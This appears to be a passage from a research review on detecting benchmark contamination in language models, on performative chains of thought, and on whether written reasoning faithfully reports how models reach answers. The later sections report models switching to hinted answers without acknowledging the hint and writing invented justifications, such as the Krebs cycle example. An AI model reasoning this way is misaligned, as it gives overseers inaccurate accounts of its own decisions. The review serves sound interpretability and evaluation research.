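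The written solutions suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model made an ordinary algebra mistake. In the correct run, it divided by 2 to get −2 < x − 1 < 4, added 1 throughout to get −1 < x < 5, and added −1 and 5. In the wrong run, it added 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one, then correctly calculated −1 + 4 = 3. The 4 that the later layers promoted could be a stored answer, but it could also be the upper bound, which the model had just used. A problem whose answer didn't appear in the working would be a better test.

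Another example looks more like retrieval. The problem is to find an infinite sum involving Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. When Yan and colleagues tripled the activations of selected neurons, the model wrote out a list of partial sums that rose from 0.5 to 2.519, then wrote that the sums approach 2. This answer is correct but contradicts the working, so it must have come from elsewhere. It may have come from the intervention itself, because the selection method favoured neurons that promote the tokens of the correct answer.

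### Resetting the trigger layers

A more direct test is to undo the training in part of the network. Yan and colleagues reset the MLP weights in some layers to their values from before the training and measured accuracy on the questions they had labelled as leaked. They also tested keeping the trained weights in a few layers and resetting the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where the paper's text gives no figure.

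| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78 | 50 |
| After training | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Only layers 18–20 keep trained weights | – | 42 |
| Only layers 21–22 keep trained weights | 80 | 32 |
| Only layers 18–22 keep trained weights | – | 46 |
| Layers 18–20 randomised | 34 | – |

Resetting the anchor layers, 18 to 20, removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Resetting the adapter layers removed less, and neither reset had much effect on the stable questions. Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as triggered by the anchor layers and partly distributed over other layers.

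The reverse test is evidence against a self-contained circuit. With trained weights in both the anchor and the adapters, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, less than the 50% it scored before any training. The drop to 34% after randomising the anchor isn't specific evidence for one either, since randomising three layers would probably damage most abilities.

The LiveMathBench results give mixed support. Accuracy on questions that had gone from wrong to right stayed at 70% whatever the researchers reset, as expected if the anchor layers serve only leaked answers. But accuracy on questions that the model had always solved was more sensitive to the resets, so the layers also contribute to some answers that the model can't have stored.

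In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, resetting the anchor reduced the number of correct answers on 38 supposedly leaked questions from 15 (39.5%) to 1 (2.6%). This is a large effect, though measured on a small sample.

### Were these questions leaked?

The first row of the table shows a problem with the labels. Every question in the MATH-500 group was supposed to be one that the model got wrong before training, yet the untrained model solved 78% of them in this experiment. Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination already active in the original model. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same model had failed these questions when the researchers assigned the labels.

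Chance could explain why a model fails a question before training and solves it afterward. If a model solves a question 78% of the time and attempts it twice, there is a 17% chance (0.22 × 0.78) that it fails the first time and succeeds the second, even with no training in between. A group of questions that went from wrong to right will include some that changed by chance, and these are likely to be moderately hard questions on which any disturbance can change the outcome.

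If an irrelevant prompt can raise accuracy by 19.4 points, the prompt's wording alone can also change many answers from wrong to right. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise how several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, measured the starting scores. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one given worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

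The labels have some independent support. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with truncated questions and found that, after training, the model completed more of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions but no more of the LiveMathBench ones. Many of the MATH-500 questions had therefore probably leaked, but the label is unreliable for any one question. The probe that separates leaked from stable questions may partly have learnt to separate questions that are hard for the model from easy ones.

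### An audit for single questions

Yan and colleagues turned their findings into an audit that acts only on suspicious questions. A probe at layer 19 scores each question. If the score is higher than the scores of 99% of a set of clean questions, the audit halves the activations of 50 neurons. If the model then stops giving a correct answer it gave before, the researchers conclude that the answer depended on the shortcut.

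The probe fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right. Accuracy on the 128 questions fell from 100% to 85.16%, or 19 fewer correct answers. The probe didn't fire on any of 30 questions from AIME 2025 or 100 from LiveMathBench, so the results there stayed the same. It also didn't fire on any of the 100 questions from OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and it fired on 3 of 100 from another recent set.

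With the activation halved, the model still correctly answered 60 of the 79 questions on which the probe fired. The audit can't determine whether the model derived those answers, retrieved them along a route that the intervention left open, or retrieved them because the remaining activation was still strong enough to trigger retrieval.

The 19 lost answers are also hard to interpret. The researchers chose the questions in a way that made the starting score 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it. The unchanged scores on clean tests don't show that the intervention doesn't affect reasoning, because the probe prevented it from running there. It would help to see the results of halving 50 random neurons on the same 79 questions, and of halving the chosen neurons on clean questions of similar difficulty, but the published results of the audit include neither control.

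An earlier version of the intervention ran on every question. Scaling down ten neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8%, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4%. Accuracy on the clean test showed no systematic pattern. This is better evidence that the neurons matter more on contaminated tests, but the effect is small compared with the gains from training.

### Watching the answer form

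A general detector would have to work on models whose training history is unknown. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a model settles on a stored answer in earlier layers than an answer it has to work out. The researchers give the model a problem followed by the word "Answer" and apply the logit lens at every layer to measure the probabilities of the ten digits, how concentrated those probabilities are, and how much they changed from the previous layer. A small neural network then classifies the whole sequence of measurements as contaminated or clean.

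He and colleagues took their contaminated examples from MATH-500 and the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024, keeping the problems whose text a model could complete exactly. The clean examples came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath. On four open models, the detector's AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.982 on the original problems. It was also better at catching rephrased problems than a test of whether the model can complete the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 63.1% of the contaminated problems after rephrasing, compared with 16.7% for the completion test. After translation into French, it flagged only 20.0%.

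The clean examples are questionable. MinervaMath, one of the three clean sets, dates from 2022, although He and colleagues write that all three appeared after the models. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated. The models could also exactly complete 8.7% to 14.4% of the supposedly clean problems. Some of these may have leaked, and others may have had predictable endings.

Since the two groups come from different tests, a detector can succeed by recognising the test. He and colleagues compare their detector with four other methods, but none is a classifier that sees only the words of the problem. The detector could also be relying on difficulty, because a model may settle early on an easy answer whether or not it has seen the question. When the researchers applied the detector to maths questions from the exam collection MMLU, it labelled 94.9% as seen. The model did much better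 on these than on the rest, which could be explained by contamination or by the detector picking out easy questions.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 32 epochs on a set of target problems and varied how many weights the training could adjust. The share of problems the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to as much as 78.5%. The detector, which they had trained beforehand, flagged 2.2% of the problems before fine-tuning and at most 45.1% afterwards. Exposure therefore changes the signal, but the detector missed more than half of the problems the model had certainly seen. Some of these misses are to be expected if the fine-tuning text contained only the problems, because the model would have had no answers to store.

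He and colleagues also give an example that they regard as recall, though the model seems to be applying a general formula even where it makes no sense. The model correctly answers that a regular pentagon must turn 72 degrees to coincide with itself, and it gives the same answer when the prompt contains only keywords such as "regular pentagon" and "symmetry". For a hexagon, it correctly answers 60 degrees. For an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides, it answers 80 degrees, which is 360 divided by 4.5, a result that a store of remembered answers wouldn't explain.

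### Probes that must beat the wording

Braun's protocol checks for surface cues directly. It trains probes on the residual stream at every layer to separate suspected leaked questions from a reference set the model hasn't seen. It also trains a classifier on features that don't depend on the tested model's memory, such as short character sequences, text length, and how predictable the text is to a different model. If this classifier separates the two sets, the protocol gives no verdict.

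The probes use activations from before the answer appears in the model's context. Otherwise, they could detect that the model can answer the question correctly, which a contaminated model can do more often. The result would then only restate the higher score that the probes were supposed to explain.

Many existing test sets fail the check on wording. On WikiMIA, a popular set of Wikipedia texts from before and after a cutoff date, a classifier with no access to the model reached an accuracy of about 86%. The newer articles cover different events, so the classifier can identify them by their vocabulary. Random samples from the training and held-out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, were much better matched, and the same kind of classifier scored 49% to 52% on them. On these samples, the protocol found no sign of exposure in two models that had seen the training part about once.

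Subtracting the classifier's accuracy from the probe's would seem a natural way to remove surface cues. In simulations with no contamination, Braun found that this produced false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the classifier used. The protocol therefore tests the shape of the probe's accuracy across layers:

T = Σ wₗ (probe accuracy at layer l − baseline accuracy at layer l)

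The weights wₗ add up to zero, so an advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out. The baseline comes from probes trained to separate two groups of unseen reference questions that differ in wording. Any pattern across layers in that comparison must come from the text.

The most informative experiment used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its creators had added to its training data a random part of PIQA, a set of common-sense questions about physical objects. These questions appeared 7 times in the training data of one version and 50 times in that of another. The random split rules out systematic differences in wording between the added questions and the rest. Braun tested both versions with two prompt lengths, and one of the four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075.

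It was a test of the version with only 7 exposures, which should have been harder to detect. Braun then repeated the baseline with different random splits and found that it varied more than the test allowed for. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and the result under the protocol was inconclusive. Braun leaves open whether models have a linear signal of familiarity at all. The signal may be too weak for this protocol to detect, or it may be nonlinear. According to Braun, an earlier probe by other researchers also did little better than chance on randomly split questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 after one exposure and 0.52 after two.

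### When exposure leaves no trace in the loss

Exposure can also happen during reinforcement learning, when benchmark questions end up among the training problems. The model practises on these questions and receives a reward for the right final answer, but never sees a written solution. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of exposure with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the solution.

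They used two measures for each layer. Decodable information is how much better a trained probe predicts the next token of the reference solution than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Used information is the same quantity for the logit lens. Information that can be decoded with a probe but not with the logit lens is present in the model but doesn't yet contribute to its output. They compared how both quantities changed for training questions and for held-out ones, so changes common to both groups cancel out.

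Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with 64 MATH-500 questions and held back another 64. They then tried to identify the training questions from the model's loss on the reference solutions.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions, one epoch | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions, two epochs | 0.908 |
| RLVR, later checkpoint | 0.494 |

After RLVR, the loss couldn't be used to tell the training questions from the others, although the training had affected the model's answers. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training questions and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones. With 64 questions in each group, the size of the resulting 8.2-point gap is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). The decline on the held-out questions contributed more to the gap than the gain on the training questions.

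The loss on the reference solutions rose by 0.56 nats (a unit of log probability) for the training questions and by almost the same amount for the others. RLVR had made the model's own solutions less like the reference solutions in general, so the rise in loss did not distinguish the leaked questions from the others. The same drift might explain why full texts became less predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the study by Yan and colleagues.

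Dai and colleagues don't think reinforcement learning always hides exposure. When they rewarded a model for reconstructing reference solutions, the used information fell less for leaked solutions than for others, while the decodable information changed by about the same amount for both. In patching experiments, the effect appeared after layer 8 on one set of problems and between layers 8 and 20 on another. It didn't follow a stable direction in the residual stream. When they repeatedly estimated the direction from resampled data, the average cosine between estimates was only 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning.

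A detector for questions leaked during RLVR therefore needs a signal other than the likelihood of a reference solution. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* addresses this gap. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of the paper, a model's reasoning becomes more uniform on questions that training has rewarded. Uniform reasoning could reveal that a model was trained on a question, but it could come from either a stored answer or a well-learned derivation.

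## Answers settled before the written reasoning ends

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer. This text may contribute nothing to the answer if the model has it in memory or can work it out in one pass through its layers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a chain of thought performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still looking for one.

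They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The four-option questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

### Reading the answer early

Boppana and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at many points and used three methods to predict which option the model would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct.

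The attention probe reads activations. An ordinary linear probe sees one token at a time, and on DeepSeek-R1 it was right only 32% of the time, probably because most tokens in a long text carry little information about the answer. An attention probe learns which tokens to rely on. It gives each token t written so far a weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and classifies the weighted average of the activations. In simplified form, the scores for the four options are

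W · Σₜ αₜhₜ

where hₜ is the activation at token t and W is a learned matrix. Averaged over all positions in the text, this probe was right 88% of the time on MMLU.

Forced answering needs no training. The researchers insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the beginning of an answer, and record which letter the model ranks highest. The text monitor is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is given only the words written so far. The researchers instruct it to infer the model's choice without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet lean towards an option.

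On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker. The measure also ignores constant gaps, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

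One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Surface cues are unlikely to explain these results, since counting words rarely reveals which of four options is correct. The probe was trained only on MMLU, so it might work less well on GPQA-Diamond, but the forced answers showed the same pattern. The forced answers are also better evidence that the remaining text was unnecessary, because the model gave its final answer without it, while the monitor only shows whether the text revealed the answer.

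However, a model that settles on an answer early has not necessarily retrieved it from memory. Models can combine two facts without writing anything, as when they use Tesla's age at death, 86, to identify radon by its atomic number. Performative text therefore shows that the model didn't need to write out its steps, but it may still have carried them out internally.

### Backtracking and early stopping

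In *Reasoning Theater*, backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations were about twice as common in responses where the model was less confident, but they also appeared where its confidence stayed high throughout. Boppana and colleagues classed a response as highly confident if the probe started at 90% or above and never fell below that, which was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses. Backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

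The timing was inconsistent too. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered in its written reasoning about twice as often after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond it did not. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift. These patterns varied with how many steps apart the researchers allowed the shift and the reconsideration to be.

The abstract also reports that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both settings kept 97% of the original accuracy. The small loss means that the omitted text would have corrected more answers than it made wrong.

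### Provisional answers and checks

A probe can detect an answer that the model later abandons. In another of DeepSeek-R1's responses, to a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found many such provisional answers. They interrupted the reasoning of three open models after every sentence and forced an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Before this boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, that it later dropped. After the boundary, the answer rarely changed. The boundary came after 13% to 23%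 of the reasoning text in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

Scalena and colleagues also found that its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. But they left out problems that a model could solve without any reasoning, where performative text is most likely.

Text that leaves the answer unchanged may still be a check. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it. If a model's check found a mistake, the answer would change and the boundary would come later, so the text after the boundary will consist largely of checks that found no mistakes, whether or not they could have found one. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling this text useless.

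They tested the influence of the text after the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after. With half the numbers altered, these figures fell to 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat understates the later text's influence, because the damaged later text followed an intact derivation, while the damaged early text had nothing after it that could repair the mistake. Even so, heavy damage to the later text changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, so the model doesn't ignore it.

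In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model had committed to the correct answer, and compared this with when its text stated that answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing but the text continued. Replacing the text at such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the answers didn't depend on the wording of those steps. The model could still have been checking its answer, though, since replacing a check that finds no error wouldn't change accuracy either.

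### The next word or the final answer

A probe may also be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on invented puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activation just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on it to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by guessing.

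This finding doesn't account for the MMLU results. Han and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and there the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned. The probe beat its baseline by 40 points even before the text had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The puzzle and MMLU experiments differed in several ways, including the model and the probe, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which difference reversed the result.

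Even when a probe can predict a model's answer before the reasoning starts, that answer may be only tentative. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of five small instruction-tuned models from activations at the last token before the reasoning. The AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks with two possible answers, but 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most. Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to support the new answer.

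This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but Cox and colleagues steered only while the model was writing its response. They didn't change the state before the reasoning, so the flips don't show that this earlier state had settled the answer. Steering also flipped few answers in a reasoning model they tried. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly predicted whether reasoning models would call a software tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test. This wide range suggests that some early decisions are firm and others are easy to reverse. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that reason in activations instead of words, whose answers can be readable early without being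 final.

### Deep-thinking tokens

These studies track a model's answer over the course of the text. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, instead track the prediction of each token through the model's layers, assuming that it settles in a later layer when the token requires more thought.

They use the logit lens to get the distribution over possible next tokens, pₗ, at every layer l, and compare it with the distribution at the last layer, p_L. The distance between the two is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

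Dₗ = H(½p_L + ½pₗ) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(pₗ)

H is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. A token settles at the first layer where the distance is 0.5 or less. A token that settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers is a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

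Suppose a ten-layer model answers 47 + 38 with "The sum is 85." Layers 9 and 10 count as late. For the token "85", the first seven layers favour unrelated words, and the rest give these probabilities:

| Layer | Probability of 85 | Probability of 75 | Distance from last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The token settles at layer 9, so it is a deep-thinking token. If the other four tokens, including the full stop, settle by layer 6, the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. The threshold is fairly lenient. If layer 8 had given 85 a probability of 0.2 and 75 a probability of 0.8, the distance would have been 0.40, and the token would have counted as settled even though the wrong answer was still more probable at that layer.

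Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of open reasoning models on three sets of competition maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond. They sampled 25 responses per question, sorted them into five groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for several other measures. The table gives the average correlation over all 32 combinations of model and test.

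| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (how far predictions are from uniform) | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Log probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Length | −0.594 |

The ratio did best, but only by a small margin, since preferring short responses would have given a correlation of 0.594. Each correlation was also computed from only five points, and the results depend heavily on the choice of distance. For GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

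The researchers then used the ratio to choose among 48 responses to each problem, keeping the half with the highest ratios and taking a majority vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS 120B scored 94.7% this way, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48, with about half the computation. They calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each response, which worked better than using the first 2,000. In the paper's sample responses, the first 50 tokens do little more than restate the problem, so the ratio can hardly reflect the effort of a derivation that the model hasn't written yet.

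### Inference or difficulty

Some examples suggest that late settling is related to inference. In one GPT-OSS response, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, 13, settled earlier when the model repeated it, as one would expect if the model had to compute it only once.

But an obscure name that the model must recall could also settle late. In the addition network that Du and colleagues trained on some wrong sums, the correct digit appeared first and the memorised one replaced it a layer later, so late settling there indicated retrieval. To separate inference from difficulty, Chen and colleagues would have needed to compare hard-to-recall facts with easy derivations and then interrupt the late layers to see which answers change, but they did neither.

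Their results also give reason to doubt that the ratio measures total effort. When they set GPT-OSS 120B to a higher level of reasoning, accuracy rose and the ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens. On one geometry problem, a wrong response had a lower ratio than a correct one but more deep-thinking tokens, with about 3,900 out of 27,724 (13.9%) compared with about 700 out of 3,725 (19.0%). *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on combining such measures, notes that so many tokens settle late that the ratio is a weak signal on its own.

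### Reasoning against an implanted memory

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning overrides its memory by implanting a wrong answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took questions that the models had originally answered correctly and fine-tuned each model to give a chosen wrong option. When asked for an immediate answer, the models then gave the implanted option for at least 87.5% of the questions in every subject. The researchers then let them reason as usual. An implanted answer that survives the reasoning is a sign that the model relied on memory, as it was in the small networks trained on wrong sums. This is a better way to label answers as recalled than going by the type of question.

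In a second intervention, they added a misleading cue to a model's own chain of thought, such as a remark that a reliable expert favours option B. They also combined the two interventions, with the cue and the memory pointing to different wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of 400 open-ended questions on which four models gave each wrong answer.

| Model | Cue alone: cued answer | Memory alone: implanted answer | Both: cued answer | Both: implanted answer |
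|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 32.0 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2 | 9.5 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 14.5 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

The two R1 models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation. Wang and colleagues class the other two as products of reinforcement learning. In their multiple-choice tests, the distilled models were more susceptible to both interventions, and smaller models were more susceptible than larger ones. All the models were hardest to mislead in maths and logic. The two groups also differ in base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

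Whether the model follows the cue or its implanted memory also depends on the question. R1-Qwen-7B mostly followed its implanted memory on the open-ended questions, but on MMLU's maths and logic questions it gave the cued answer 76.2% of the time and the implanted one 5.9%. Following the cue is also an odd measure of reasoning, because accepting an expert's word is not inference, and Wang and colleagues treat resistance to the cue as a sign of stronger reasoning.

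They also forced an answer after each step of the reasoning. When the final answer came from reasoning, the implanted answer scored high at first, then fell as the correct answer rose. An answer forced early would have been the implanted one, even though the model later switched to the correct one. When the final answer came from memory, the implanted answer stayed ahead throughout, and the model sometimes wrote an argument for it, much as models do for a hint in the prompt. One altered model's argument placed the Krebs cycle, part of how cells release energy, between the two membranes of the mitochondrion. Before the fine-tuning, the model had correctly placed the cycle in the central matrix.

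The attention heads whose activations best predicted the outcome were in layers 12 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B and layers 15 to 20 of R1-Qwen-7B. In R1-Llama-8B, copying the activations of the top 5% of heads from the original model into the altered one restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for random heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that these heads control the choice between reasoning and retrieval. The comparison with random heads shows that they affect the answer, but they could just be carrying the chosen answer. Copying their activations from a different question, with a different correct option, would help distinguish these explanations.

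### Training a model to forget its shortcuts

Wang and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning also rewards retrieval. GRPO converts each answer's reward r into a score relative to its group:

score = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, deriving the right answer twice and getting it wrong six times. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, each derived answer scores 1.73. If the model instead recalls the right answer in four of the six failed attempts, each derived answer scores only 0.58, and so does each recalled answer.

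Their method, FARL (forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning), adds an unlearning step after each GRPO update. This makes the model less likely to give the correct answer immediately after the question, so it has to rely more on its reasoning. They trained two distilled models on MMLU's maths and logic questions and tested them with conflicting cues and memories. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Cued answer | Implanted answer | Accuracy, maths and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
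|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | None added | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | GRPO | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | FARL | 19.7 | 23.4 | 89.1 | 75.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | None added | 76.2 | 5.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 35.6 | 23.1 | 93.2 | 71.2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | FARL | 29.5 | 20.1 | 92.4 | 72.4 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. FARL made both models somewhat harder to mislead than GRPO did and added 1.2 points in other subjects, but R1-Qwen-7B did slightly better in maths and logic with GRPO alone. That model also gave the implanted answer more often after either kind of training than before. One reason may be that an answer can't match both the cue and the memory, so the memory determines the answer more often when the cue has less influence.

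FARL's small advantage over GRPO could come from longer responses rather than from forgetting shortcuts. Responses did become longer under FARL, and penalising immediate answers may have encouraged the model to write more. Unlearning the answers to unrelated questions during the same training would show whether it matters which answers the model forgets.

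## Hinted answers and reasoning written to justify them

Wang and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's weights. Planting one in the prompt is much easier, and researchers do this to test whether written reasoning accurately reports how the model reached its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

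### The professor's opinion

One MMLU question asks which culture, formerly known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. In an example from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), a model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it asserts that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and never mentions the professor.

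The usual measure counts only the responses in which the model switched:

acknowledgement rate = (switched to the hinted option and admitted it) / (switched to the hinted option)

If a hint changes 30 answers and the model's responses acknowledge its influence in 12 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. Chua and Evans used another language model to judge the responses. A response counted only if it described the hint's effect on the answer, not if it merely repeated the hint.

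When a professor's opinion led DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to change its answer, it acknowledged the hint's influence 59% of the time. The rate was 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Reasoning models from Google and Alibaba reached 68% and 47%, while the best non-reasoning model reached 13%. Rates were lower for less explicit hints. One such hint was a black square beside the suggested option. The same mark had appeared beside the right answers to some easy questions earlier in the prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence 25% of the time. When the user just replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer gave the reply as the reason.

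Models sometimes switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. Randomness or small differences in wording changed 1% to 5% of models' answers, while the hints changed about 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. A few of the responses that don't mention the hint may therefore describe the model's reasoning accurately.

Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary training teaches models not to mention hints. Developers often train non-reasoning models with a reward model that scores the whole response, and an admission such as "I should respect the professor's choice" may lower the score. When GPT-4o was used as the reward model, it preferred the responses that did not mention the hint. This is indirect evidence, since developers' own reward models are not public.

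### The result depends on the judge

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all favouring a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

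Young used a second judging procedure, which first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table compares the two procedures' results, in percent, for the five hints that add text to the prompt.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
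| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unethical | Somebody broke into the answer database | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The phrase search and Claude's judgments differ most on the professor hint. A response that mentions the professor and then defends his option with its own arguments will pass the phrase search, but it can fail with Claude, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the phrase search and seventh under Claude.

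This makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Yanda Chen and colleagues measured 39% with similar hints in 2025. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The difference between hints that cite authority or consistency and hints that involve cheating holds up better when Claude judges the responses than under the phrase search, where the hint citing a professor has the highest rate.

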